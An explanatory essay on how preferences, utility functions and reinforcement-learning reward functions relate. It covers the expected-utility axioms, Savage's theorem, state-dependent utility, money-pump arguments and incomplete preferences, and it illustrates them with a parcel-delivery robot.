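# Preferences, utility and reward: how each is derived and what it assumes

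## What do preference, utility and reward mean?

Preferences, utility functions and reward functions are three ways of describing what an agent wants. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a robot. A preference is a comparison between two options. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. A reward function gives a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and the agent does well when the total is large. Preferences and utility are standard tools in economics and the philosophy of rational choice. Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

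Writers in these fields often use "preference", "utility" and "reward" interchangeably. This is often harmless, but the three are different things. A utility function can represent preferences only if the preferences meet certain conditions, and a reward function can represent them only if they also meet a condition about time. "Utility" and "reward" also have older, psychological meanings, and a writer can shift from an old meaning to a new one without anyone noticing.

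### Preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. "Ana prefers coffee to tea" states a preference because it compares two things and attributes the comparison to someone. "Coffee is better than tea" makes a comparison without attributing it to anyone, and "Coffee is good" is an evaluation that makes no comparison.

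Economists usually describe preferences over bundles of goods, whereas most philosophers describe preferences over propositions, that is, ways the world might be. In the encyclopedia's example, whether a person prefers a batch of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to light a fire or build a shelter, so she is really ranking the results.

The notation is short. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and the full set of such comparisons is the agent's preference relation. Two further relations follow from it:

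- X ≻ Y (the agent strictly prefers X) holds when X ≽ Y and not Y ≽ X.
- X ~ Y (the agent is indifferent) holds when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.

These definitions don't guarantee that the agent can compare every pair of options, or that its comparisons form a single ranking from best to worst, so each of these is an extra assumption.

Suppose a delivery robot carries one parcel from a depot to a customer. The parcel can arrive on time (A), late (B) or broken (C). The robot prefers A to B and B to C, written A ≻ B ≻ C. This ranking doesn't show whether a late parcel is nearly as good as one that arrives on time or nearly as bad as a broken one.

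A preference is also distinct from a choice. It is an evaluation that may lead an agent to choose as it does on a particular occasion. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed abolishing this distinction by defining preferences in terms of choices, with no reference to mental states. According to the encyclopedia, his proposal was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not adopted it.

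### Utility: from pleasure to a numerical scale

In plain English "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how the word's meaning changed several times, beginning with Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher whose followers became known as utilitarians. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defined utility as the property of an object whereby it tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", which he took to be the same thing. Strictly, then, Bentham's utility is a tendency to produce pleasure, such as a blanket's tendency to please the person sleeping under it, and not the pleasure itself. Bentham came to regret the word, complaining in a note of 1822 that "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had kept people from accepting his principle.

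The definition entered economics in the 1870s, when William Stanley Jevons adopted it outright. In *The theory of political economy*, he described the problem of economics as maximising pleasure. According to Broome, later economists began applying the word to people rather than objects, so that someone's "utility" came to mean her own good, or welfare. Welfare is a broader notion than pleasure, unless one agrees with Bentham that they are the same.

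Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, and argued that economists should therefore use only the order in which a person ranks her options. Earlier economists had held that a person prefers X to Y because X yields her more utility. After Pareto, economists started from the preference and used utility to represent it. In the 1930s John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued for excluding quantities of utility altogether. This left ordinal utility, which uses numbers to show only the order of the options. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 can represent the ranking of the robot's three outcomes, and so can 100, 2 and −7.

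Preferences over gambles can yield utility numbers that convey more than the order of the outcomes. Suppose the robot can take a short cut over cobblestones, which delivers the parcel on time (A) with probability 0.8 and breaks it (C) with probability 0.2, or a smooth detour that is certain to make it late (B). The short cut is a lottery, an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, and is written 0.8A + 0.2C. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C does not settle whether the robot should prefer this lottery to B. An agent's ranking of lotteries shows something about the spacing of the outcomes. If the robot takes the short cut even at a high risk of breakage, it does not consider B much better than C. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out how to derive numbers from such preferences in 1926, but his work got little attention. John von Neumann and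 Oskar Morgenstern did it again in 1944, when they stated the theorem that expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the outcomes, can represent any preferences over lotteries that satisfy four axioms. They published the proof in the second edition of their book, in 1947. By the early 1940s few economists still supported expected utility theory. The historian of economics Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, dates its recovery to von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

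In the usual history, as Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* summarises it, economists treated utility as measurable from about 1870 to 1910, then moved to treating it only as a ranking, a change Hicks completed in 1939. But Moscati (2013), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis*, finds that today's notion of cardinal utility, a scale on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary, entered economics between 1909 and 1944, during the supposed move away from measurement. The utility of 1944 was not a return to Bentham's, because von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences and built numbers to fit them, without measuring pleasure.

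Economists still use "utility" for a person's good when they judge policies, but for the value of a function that represents her preferences when they predict behaviour. Broome's *Lessons from economics* shows the trouble this has caused. Suppose that the goodness of a day for someone is the number of hours she spends on philosophy. If her utility in the second, technical sense also measures her good, then one hour for certain is exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none. This is a substantive claim about risk that the technical definition does not imply, and the certain hour may well be better. Her utility could rise more and more slowly as her good increases, and then risk to her good would count against an option.

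Kenneth Arrow gave a similar warning in 1951. He pointed out that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square and describe the same person as maximising the expected square root of her utility on the new scale. Their scale is more convenient, but it has no special ethical standing. John Harsanyi nevertheless argued that these utilities express how much importance people attach to their needs. Broome traces this argument to a misreading of the word "utility". He objects to the inference, but allows that the conclusion has a better defence, which Harsanyi's own work supplied.

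The robot has a utility function in the technical sense if its preferences satisfy the axioms, even though it may feel no pleasure and perhaps nothing is good or bad for it.

### Reward: from the animal laboratory to the training run

In everyday speech, a reward is something pleasant that a person gets for what they have done. The technical term comes from psychology. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces it to two ideas from research on animal behaviour. Edward Thorndike's Law of Effect holds that animals tend to repeat actions that had satisfying results, and B. F. Skinner's operant conditioning is the shaping of behaviour through its consequences.

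The mathematics came from Richard Bellman and others, who in the 1950s developed methods for computing the best sequence of actions in a system whose workings are known. These methods involved no learning. The psychologists' word "reinforcement" came into use in this line of work in the 1960s, and Harry Klopf later revived the idea of learning by trial and error, which Lambert considers crucial to the field's success from the 1980s on.

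Some of the psychology survives as an analogy. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, whom Lambert quotes, compared the rewards in a learning program to an animal's primary rewards, such as food, which evolution has hard-wired because they bear on reproduction. A sound that regularly comes before food can become rewarding too, and a program's learned predictions of future reward play a similar role. The analogy concerns the role of rewards in learning. Within the mathematics a reward is simply a number, and the analogy gives no reason to think that the program enjoys anything.

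Even when "reward" means a number, it can refer to either a reward function or a reward signal. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step. A reward signal is the series of numbers that the learner receives in training. The two can differ if, for example, the designer's rule gives −10 for a broken parcel, but a faulty sensor at the customer's door registers the parcel as intact and the learner receives +10.

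The source of the reward is also somewhat ambiguous. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of the field, includes a diagram of an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with its goal. A few pages later, in the formal definition of a decision process, the environment sends the reward. The formulas for adding up rewards are the same in both cases. But a reward the agent computes this way expresses a goal it already has, while a reward sent by the environment could differ from the agent's goal.

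### The vocabulary of acting over time

A utility function can rank the robot's final outcomes without representing how the robot reached them. Reinforcement learning divides the run into steps. At each time t, the world is in a state sₜ (here, the robot's position, the clock and the condition of the parcel). The agent takes an action aₜ, such as turning or driving on. It receives a reward rₜ, and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. When the agent can see the whole state, Murphy and the rest of the field call this a Markov decision process. Often the agent sees only part of the state, called an observation oₜ. For example, the robot's camera may show a door that could belong to any of several houses.

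A history is the sequence of what the agent has observed and done so far, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). Many authors call it a trajectory, and some include the states and rewards in it. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. When the current observation doesn't give enough information about the state, the policy can depend on the history instead.

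The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. The return adds up the rewards from time t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward more the later it comes. Suppose the robot's run takes three steps, with a reward of −1 for each of the first two, which use up battery, and +10 for an on-time delivery at the third. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. If the parcel breaks and the last reward is −10, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 8.1 = −10.

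According to Murphy, the discount factor γ serves two purposes. It keeps the total discounted reward finite when a task has no end, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, and it encourages the agent to reach goals sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. An agent with γ = 0 maximises only the next reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction will end at the next step. For a task of known, fixed length, γ can be 1.

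The value of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect from there:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, π]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. If the robot's policy is to take the cobblestones, with an 80% chance of the first history and a 20% chance of the second, the value of starting at the depot is 0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.96. Value looks ahead in a way that reward does not. The step away from the depot has a reward of −1, and yet the depot has a positive value, because of what is likely to follow. Lambert warns of a further confusion here, since in discussions of AI and ethics a "value" is a moral principle, and papers on training language models use both senses without always marking which is which.

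Murphy observes that choosing a policy to maximise expected reward is an instance of maximising expected utility, where the utility is the sum of rewards. It is much less clear that every goal can be expressed as maximising expected reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that it can, a claim known as the reward hypothesis.

### The order of construction

Choices, preferences, a utility function, a reward function, a reward signal and a learned goal form a sequence. Each after the first can be built from the one before it, given an assumption. The learned goal is whatever a trained system actually steers towards.

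| Step | In the robot's case | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Choices to preferences | The robot takes the detour, and an observer infers that it prefers B to the lottery | The choice reflects a stable ranking and not an error, a habit or chance |
| Preferences to utility | A, B and C get numbers whose averages rank the lotteries correctly | The preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms |
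| Utility to reward function | Each step of the run gets a number | The worth of a whole history is a sum of amounts, one for each step |
| Reward function to reward signal | Sensors and software deliver the numbers during training | The delivered numbers match the rule |
| Reward signal to learned goal | The trained robot heads for punctual delivery, or for something else that went with high reward | Training on the signal gives the system the goal that the signal was meant to express |

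This is the logical order, but engineers seldom follow it from the start. Many write down a reward function without stating a preference relation. Others fit a reward function to human judgements, which yields a reward model. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning start from an agent's observed behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it, so they make the first three assumptions in the table at once.

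## How is a utility function built from preferences?

The simplest utility function represents only the order of preferences. Suppose the delivery robot acts on its owner's preferences, and she has compared the outcomes on a finite list. If her comparisons are complete (for any two outcomes X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X) and transitive (if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z), numbers can represent them. Each outcome's number is how many outcomes on the list it is at least as good as, counting itself. A broken parcel gets 1, a late one 2 and an on-time one 3. If she is indifferent between two outcomes, they get the same number.

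If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, its utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive but leave some pairs of options unranked, a utility function can still give every preferred option a higher number than the option it is preferred to. But a higher number then doesn't always mean that the agent prefers that option.

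### Rankings of infinitely many options

The same approach works for an infinite set if it is countable, meaning that its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Fishburn's proof assigns numbers to the listed options one at a time. A new option gets a number above all the earlier ones if it is preferred to every earlier option, and a number below them if every earlier option is preferred to it. If it falls between two earlier options, it gets a number between theirs. Such a number always exists, because there is a fraction between any two different numbers.

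A complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function if the set being ranked is too large to list, such as the points of a plane. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. Suppose the owner scores each delivery for condition and punctuality, and each score can be any real number from 0 to 1. She always prefers the delivery in better condition, however small the difference, and looks at punctuality only to break ties.

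Suppose some function u represented this ranking. For each condition score x, the delivery (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so there is a gap between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). The gaps for two different scores can't overlap, because even the least punctual delivery with the higher condition score beats the most punctual delivery with the lower one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each condition score would have a fraction of its own. But the scores are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, which are uncountable, and there are only countably many fractions, so u can't exist.

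The economist Gérard Debreu found a condition that excludes such cases. A ranking is continuous if a strict preference between two options always holds after small enough changes to them. The owner's ranking is not continuous. She prefers (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0), but her preference reverses if the condition of the punctual parcel falls below 0.5 by any amount. In 1954 Debreu showed that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of the points of a plane, or of bundles of any finite number of goods, has a continuous utility function. His proof contained a gap, which he later closed.

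### The axioms for lotteries

Ordinal utilities like these don't determine whether the robot should take the short cut (0.8A + 0.2C) or the detour (B for certain). If A, B and C have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the short cut has the higher average, at 2.6 compared with 2. If they have utilities 10, 9 and 0, which keep the same order, the detour is higher, at 9 compared with 8. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the rule of maximising expected utility would be indefensible if utility were only ordinal, because the option it recommends would often depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

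Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a ranking that covers lotteries as well as outcomes, and they require it to satisfy four axioms. In the table, L, M and N stand for any lotteries, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that yields it with probability 1.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | The comparisons form a single ranking |
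| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some probability p | Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between |
| Independence | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p above 0 | Mixing the same lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the comparison unchanged |

Continuity here concerns changes in probabilities, whereas Debreu's condition concerns changes in the options themselves.

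Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain independence by splitting a mixed lottery into two stages. Suppose the customer has a 10% chance of cancelling the order before the robot sets out. If she cancels, the planned route makes no difference. If she doesn't, the owner faces the same choice between routes as before. An owner who prefers the detour when the order is firm should therefore still prefer it when the customer might cancel.

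The two-stage reading assumes that only the final probabilities matter. Two successive coin tosses, with a prize only if both land heads, count as a single one-in-four chance of the prize. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this assumption as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, while Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh build it into their account of a lottery.

The theorem is that a preference relation over lotteries satisfies the axioms if and only if there is a function u for which

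L ≽ M if and only if u(L) ≥ u(M), and

u(p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The top line makes u a utility function, and the bottom line makes the utility of a lottery equal to the expected utility of its outcomes x₁ to xₙ. The theorem also makes u unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that any other function v with both properties has the form v = au + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number.

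The theorem's truth does not depend on whether a rational agent has to obey the axioms. Outcomes can be of any kind, including whole histories of the robot's runs, but dividing a history's utility into a reward for each step requires another axiom.

### Finding the robot's numbers

The usual proof of the theorem constructs the function u. For the robot, we set u(A) = 1 for the best outcome and u(C) = 0 for the worst. These two numbers are arbitrary, like 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water on the Celsius scale.

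Next, the owner compares a late parcel (B) with the lottery qA + (1 − q)C as q rises from 0 to 1. When q is 0, the lottery is a broken parcel, and she prefers B. When q is 1, the lottery is a punctual parcel, and she prefers the lottery. Continuity implies that she is indifferent at some value of q. Independence implies that there is only one such value, because a greater chance of the better outcome always makes the lottery better. If this value is 0.8, she is indifferent between the short cut and the detour, and u(B) = 0.8.

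By independence, the owner can now replace B with the lottery 0.8A + 0.2C wherever B appears. Suppose a third route yields 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C. After the replacement, the chance of A is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74, and the rest is C. The route's expected utility is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces to some chance of A and otherwise C. The owner prefers the lottery with the greater chance of A, and expected utility equals that chance, so it ranks the lotteries correctly. If rain makes the cobblestones slippery and the short cut becomes 0.7A + 0.3C, the owner prefers the detour, because its expected utility is 0.8 and the short cut's is 0.7.

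The method also works for outcomes better or worse than both fixed points. Suppose the owner is indifferent between a punctual delivery and an even chance of winning a large new contract (D) or breaking the parcel (C). Then 1 = 0.5 × u(D) + 0.5 × 0, so u(D) = 2. Suppose she is also indifferent between a broken parcel for certain and a lottery that gives a punctual delivery with probability 0.99 and an injured pedestrian (E) with probability 0.01. Then 0 = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × u(E), so u(E) = −99.

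The procedure finds the owner's utilities by assuming that she maximises expected utility, which may look circular. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that the procedure applies the principle backwards, working out an agent's desires from her choices rather than her best choice from her beliefs and desires. Scientists measure other hidden quantities in a similar way, by assuming how they relate to something observable. The assumption about the owner can be false. She might rank a late parcel between a punctual one and a broken one, yet prefer it to every lottery with any chance of breakage. No value of q would then make her indifferent, and the procedure would find no utility for B.

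In the robot's case the utility of a lottery equals a chance of A, so one could describe the owner's preferences without mentioning utility. *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) offers a general interpretation of this kind, in which the expected utility of a lottery is the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. For the robot, the other lottery could be a rival courier who is late with probability 0.8 and punctual with probability 0.2. If ties count as wins, a punctual parcel wins with probability 1, a late one with probability 0.8 and a broken one with probability 0, and these probabilities are the utilities of the three outcomes.

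### Which numbers carry meaning

Under the uniqueness clause, the owner could replace u with 100u − 20 but not with u², even though squaring keeps the three outcomes in the same order.

| | u | 100u − 20 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time (A) | 1 | 80 | 1 |
| Late (B) | 0.8 | 60 | 0.64 |
| Broken (C) | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Average for 0.7A + 0.3C | 0.7 | 50 | 0.7 |
| Better option by this scale | B | B | The lottery |
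| B's number divided by A's | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Drop from A to B divided by drop from B to C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Multiplying every utility by 100 and subtracting 20 does the same to every average, so the comparison between B and the lottery does not change. Squaring lowers B's number but leaves A's and C's unchanged, which reverses the comparison. Arrow could describe a person with a squared scale only because he also changed the rule, from averaging the numbers to averaging their square roots.

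The zero point of a utility scale has no meaning. A broken parcel has utility 0 on the scale u and −20 on the scale 100u − 20, but we can't infer from either number that it is neutral or bad for the owner. Ratios of utilities have no meaning either, because they change with the scale. B has 80% of A's utility on the first scale and 75% on the second. Temperature ratios change in the same way, since 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

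Ratios of differences do have meaning. On both permitted scales, the drop from a punctual parcel to a late one is a quarter of the drop from a late parcel to a broken one. This ratio gives the odds at which the owner would be indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble, which are one chance of breakage to every four chances of punctuality.

### Risk, pleasure and other people

Suppose the owner also ranks sums of money, with u(€0) = 0 and u(€100) = 1, and is indifferent between €50 for certain and a 70% chance of €100 and otherwise nothing. Then u(€50) = 0.7. An even chance of €100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, so she prefers the certain €50, although the average payout is the same. The utility function already reflects her caution, because the first €50 adds 0.7 and the next €50 adds only 0.3. Subtracting more for risk from her expected utility would count the risk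 twice.

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximising expected utility in 1738 to explain why people would pay only a modest sum to play the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game with an infinite average payout. He argued that extra money is worth less to a person the more she already has. Bernoulli therefore used the shape of the utility function to explain a person's caution, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the shape from her caution, whatever its cause. The figure of 0.7 might mean that the second €50 would do the owner less good than the first, that she dislikes uncertainty, or both.

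The utility function can't represent a taste for gambling itself. Someone who enjoys suspense might prefer two coin tosses to a single draw with the same final chances, but the theory treats the two as the same lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this limit and doubted that anyone could express a "specific utility of gambling" in their framework without contradiction.

The numbers mix a person's attitude to risk with everything else she cares about, so u(B) = 0.8 doesn't mean that a late parcel gives her four-fifths of the pleasure of a punctual one. Ratios of utility differences are meaningful, but even they need not measure how strongly she feels. The axioms for lotteries don't involve judgements about strength of preference, such as whether she prefers A to B more than she prefers B to C. Fishburn treats those judgements in a separate chapter.

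Economists nevertheless routinely use these utilities to measure welfare. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2022) argues that natural assumptions about welfare lead to a different measure. This measure captures the intensity of a person's welfare but needs only ordinal evidence, such as her choices or her own comparisons of how well off she would be. He finds that social welfare analysis changes when economists use his measure instead of utility.

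Utilities can't be compared between people either. Suppose the customer has utilities of 1, 0.3 and 0 for A, B and C, because she needs the parcel today. Adding her utilities to the owner's gives 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for the detour and 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 for the slippery short cut, so the short cut seems better for the two of them together. But 10u represents the owner's preferences equally well. On that scale the detour gets 8 + 0.3 = 8.3 and the short cut 7 + 0.7 = 7.7, so the detour now seems better, although neither person's preferences have changed. Requiring everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1 would treat the gap between best and worst as equally important for each person, and nothing in their preferences over lotteries supports this.

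### When the probabilities are unknown

So far the owner has known the probabilities, but often nobody can tell her the chance that the cobblestones will break a parcel. Ramsey's 1926 method derives both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents the method as starting with a proposition that she doesn't care about in itself, such as that the number of stars is even. Suppose she is indifferent between a bet that yields A if the number is even and C if it is odd, and a bet with these results swapped. If she ranks bets by expected utility, she must assign each possibility probability 1/2.

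We can then use bets on the stars instead of even-chance lotteries to find her utilities, and use those utilities to find her other probabilities. Suppose she is indifferent between a late parcel for sure and a bet that yields A if a particular bridge is open and C if it is shut. Then P(open) × 1 + P(shut) × 0 = 0.8, so she gives the bridge an 80% chance of being open.

The best-known theorem of this kind is in the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage starts with a set of states, which are the ways the world might be for all the agent knows. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, if the short cut is safe only on dry cobblestones, taking it yields A when they are dry and C when they are wet, while taking the detour yields B either way. The agent ranks acts, which are described without probabilities.

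Savage's axioms require the ranking to be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect the comparison between them, a condition much like independence. *Context-dependent Utilities* describes another axiom, that the agent's preference between two constant acts, given some event, must not depend on the event. A constant act has the same outcome in every state. If the owner prefers a punctual parcel to a late one in dry weather, she must prefer it in wet weather too. Her choice of which of two events to bet on must not depend on the prize, and she must strictly prefer at least one act to another. Finally, she must be able to divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them leaves a strict preference in place. This requires infinitely many states.

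Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a probability P and a utility function u such that, for any two acts f and g,

f ≽ g if and only if Σ P(s) u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) u(g(s)),

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s and Σ adds up the terms for all the states. (With infinitely many states, an average over P replaces the sum.) The utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, as before, and the probability is unique. An observer could apparently read off the agent's beliefs from her choices.

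The probability is unique only under the further assumption that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Suppose there are only two states, dry and wet, and the owner gives each a probability of 1/2, with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 for A, B and C in either state. The short cut then has an expected utility of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5, and the detour has 0.8. Suppose instead that she gives dry a probability of 2/3 and wet 1/3, but cares twice as much about deliveries in wet weather, so the utilities in that state are 2, 1.6 and 0. The short cut then has 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.67, and the detour has 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 1.6 = 1.07. Every act's expected utility is 4/3 of what it was before, so the owner makes the same choices in both cases.

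*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a general formula that covers both cases. Let p and q be any two probability distributions that give every state a nonzero probability. If the utilities in each state s are multiplied by p(s)/q(s), then q with the new utilities gives every act the same expected utility as p with the old ones. The choices therefore fit any probabilities, as long as none is zero.

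Savage's axiom about constant acts excludes an owner who ranks an umbrella above sunglasses in the rain and below them in the sun, because her order of outcomes changes with the state. It doesn't exclude doubling all the utilities in wet weather, because that leaves the order unchanged. The axiom about bets doesn't exclude it either, because the lower probability of wet weather exactly cancels the higher stakes.

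Baccelli adapts an example with two currencies. Suppose that a dollar will be worth one euro after one election result and half a euro after the other, and that someone is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar after the first result and a bet that pays a dollar after the second. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same utility for her either way will infer that she thinks the two results equally likely. But a euro buys two dollars after the second result and only one after the first, so she values a bet that pays a euro after the second result twice as much. An observer who assumes that a euro has the same utility either way will therefore infer that she gives the first result a probability of 1/3 and the second 2/3. The observers infer different probabilities from the same preferences because they make different assumptions about which currency has constant utility.

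The owner can still choose well, since the same acts are best under both descriptions, but the difference matters to an observer who wants to know what she believes. The observer could ask her, but that means accepting evidence other than her choices. Among theorists who allow only choices as evidence, the prevailing view is that choices can reveal an agent's beliefs only if she has some influence over which state comes about. Baccelli argues instead that, under certain assumptions, choices can reveal beliefs even without such influence. He also finds that the problem is less severe for agents who depart from expected utility than for those who maximise it.

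## Why should an agent's preferences obey the axioms?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that anyone's preferences should satisfy the axioms. The most common argument that they should is the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent that breaks an axiom pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to defend all four axioms this way.

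### Transitivity

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in 1955. A candidate for a university post is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth $500 to her. But she prefers C to A, because a difference of $1,000 outweighs rank. The dean gives her contract A and charges $20 for each exchange. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the exchanges.

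A candidate who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid this. She sees that if she holds B, she will pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would leave her with A again, but $60 poorer. She would rather stop at C, having paid $20, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. She hasn't been exploited, because she prefers the contract she paid for to the one she started with.

Gustafsson answers with a different order of offers. The dean first offers to end the meeting for $20, leaving her with A. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she refuses that, C for free. If she refuses everything, she keeps A. She reasons backwards from the end:

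- At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A.
- At the middle offer she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B.
- At the opening offer she is therefore choosing between B and A less $20. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays.

She has paid $20 for a contract she could have kept by refusing every offer, and she paid because she looked ahead. In a longer version of the scheme, she pays more than $1,000,000.

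She could still escape by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and sticking to that plan, a policy known as resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that she would have to refuse C at the last offer even though she prefers it to A. She could instead change her preferences to fit the plan, but then she would be giving up the cycle, and the argument's conclusion is that she should give it up. His objection relies on the principle that only the options still open should affect a choice. Without that principle, the argument fails against a resolute agent.

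Some cyclic preferences still look reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each step up causes a negligible increase in pain and earns him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial back. Every step seems worth taking, but the highest settings are so painful that he would give up his whole fortune to return to 0. Defenders of transitivity reply that he can't use his preferences to decide where to stop, since at every setting he prefers another one.

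Money pumps like the dean's rule out cycles of strict preference, but transitivity also applies to indifference. Suppose a coffee drinker has 1,000 cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, but she prefers the first cup to the last. Gustafsson turns cases like this into strict cycles by making some options slightly worse. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between C and A. Gustafsson takes a cent away from A to get a slightly worse option, A⁻. She should now prefer C to A⁻ but still prefer A⁻ to B, so she strictly prefers A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A⁻. This assumes that any loss, however small, turns indifference into preference.

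### Completeness

When an agent prefers neither of two options, making one slightly better or worse doesn't always create a preference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone who must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But the dollar may make no difference, in which case she has a preferential gap, which completeness forbids. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. She can still pick one arbitrarily, but that doesn't show that she values the two equally.

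Perhaps she has a ranking but hasn't worked it out yet. The encyclopedia accepts that reflection would fill some gaps in a ranking in only one way, but it could fill others in several ways, and some it may not fill at all. Its examples of gaps that may remain include the choice between destroying the pyramids of Giza and letting the giant panda die out.

In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann studied utility theory without the completeness axiom. In his example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, and prefers the lottery when coffee is unlikely. She need not switch at an exact probability, and over some range she may have no preference. Aumann showed that an expected-utility function can still give the preferred option in each pair a higher number, but, as in Fishburn's result, a higher number no longer implies a preference.

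A single utility function can't represent gaps in an agent's preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both, so pepperoni and mushroom would have equal utility, contradicting the person's preference for pepperoni.

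A set of functions can represent such preferences exactly. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the other axioms, with a suitable form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

L ≽ M if and only if the expected utility of L is at least that of M for every u in U.

Suppose the robot's owner can't decide how bad a late parcel is. Her set contains one utility function with u(B) = 0.8 and another with u(B) = 0.6. Both have u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. A lottery that gives a punctual parcel with probability p and a broken one otherwise has expected utility p under both functions. She prefers the late parcel when p is below 0.6 and the lottery when p is above 0.8. In between, the functions disagree and she has no preference. Raising p from 0.70 to 0.71 improves the lottery under both functions but doesn't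 make her prefer it to the late parcel. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that when the probabilities are unknown too, dropping completeness gives a set of expected utilities that can differ in their probabilities as well as their utilities.

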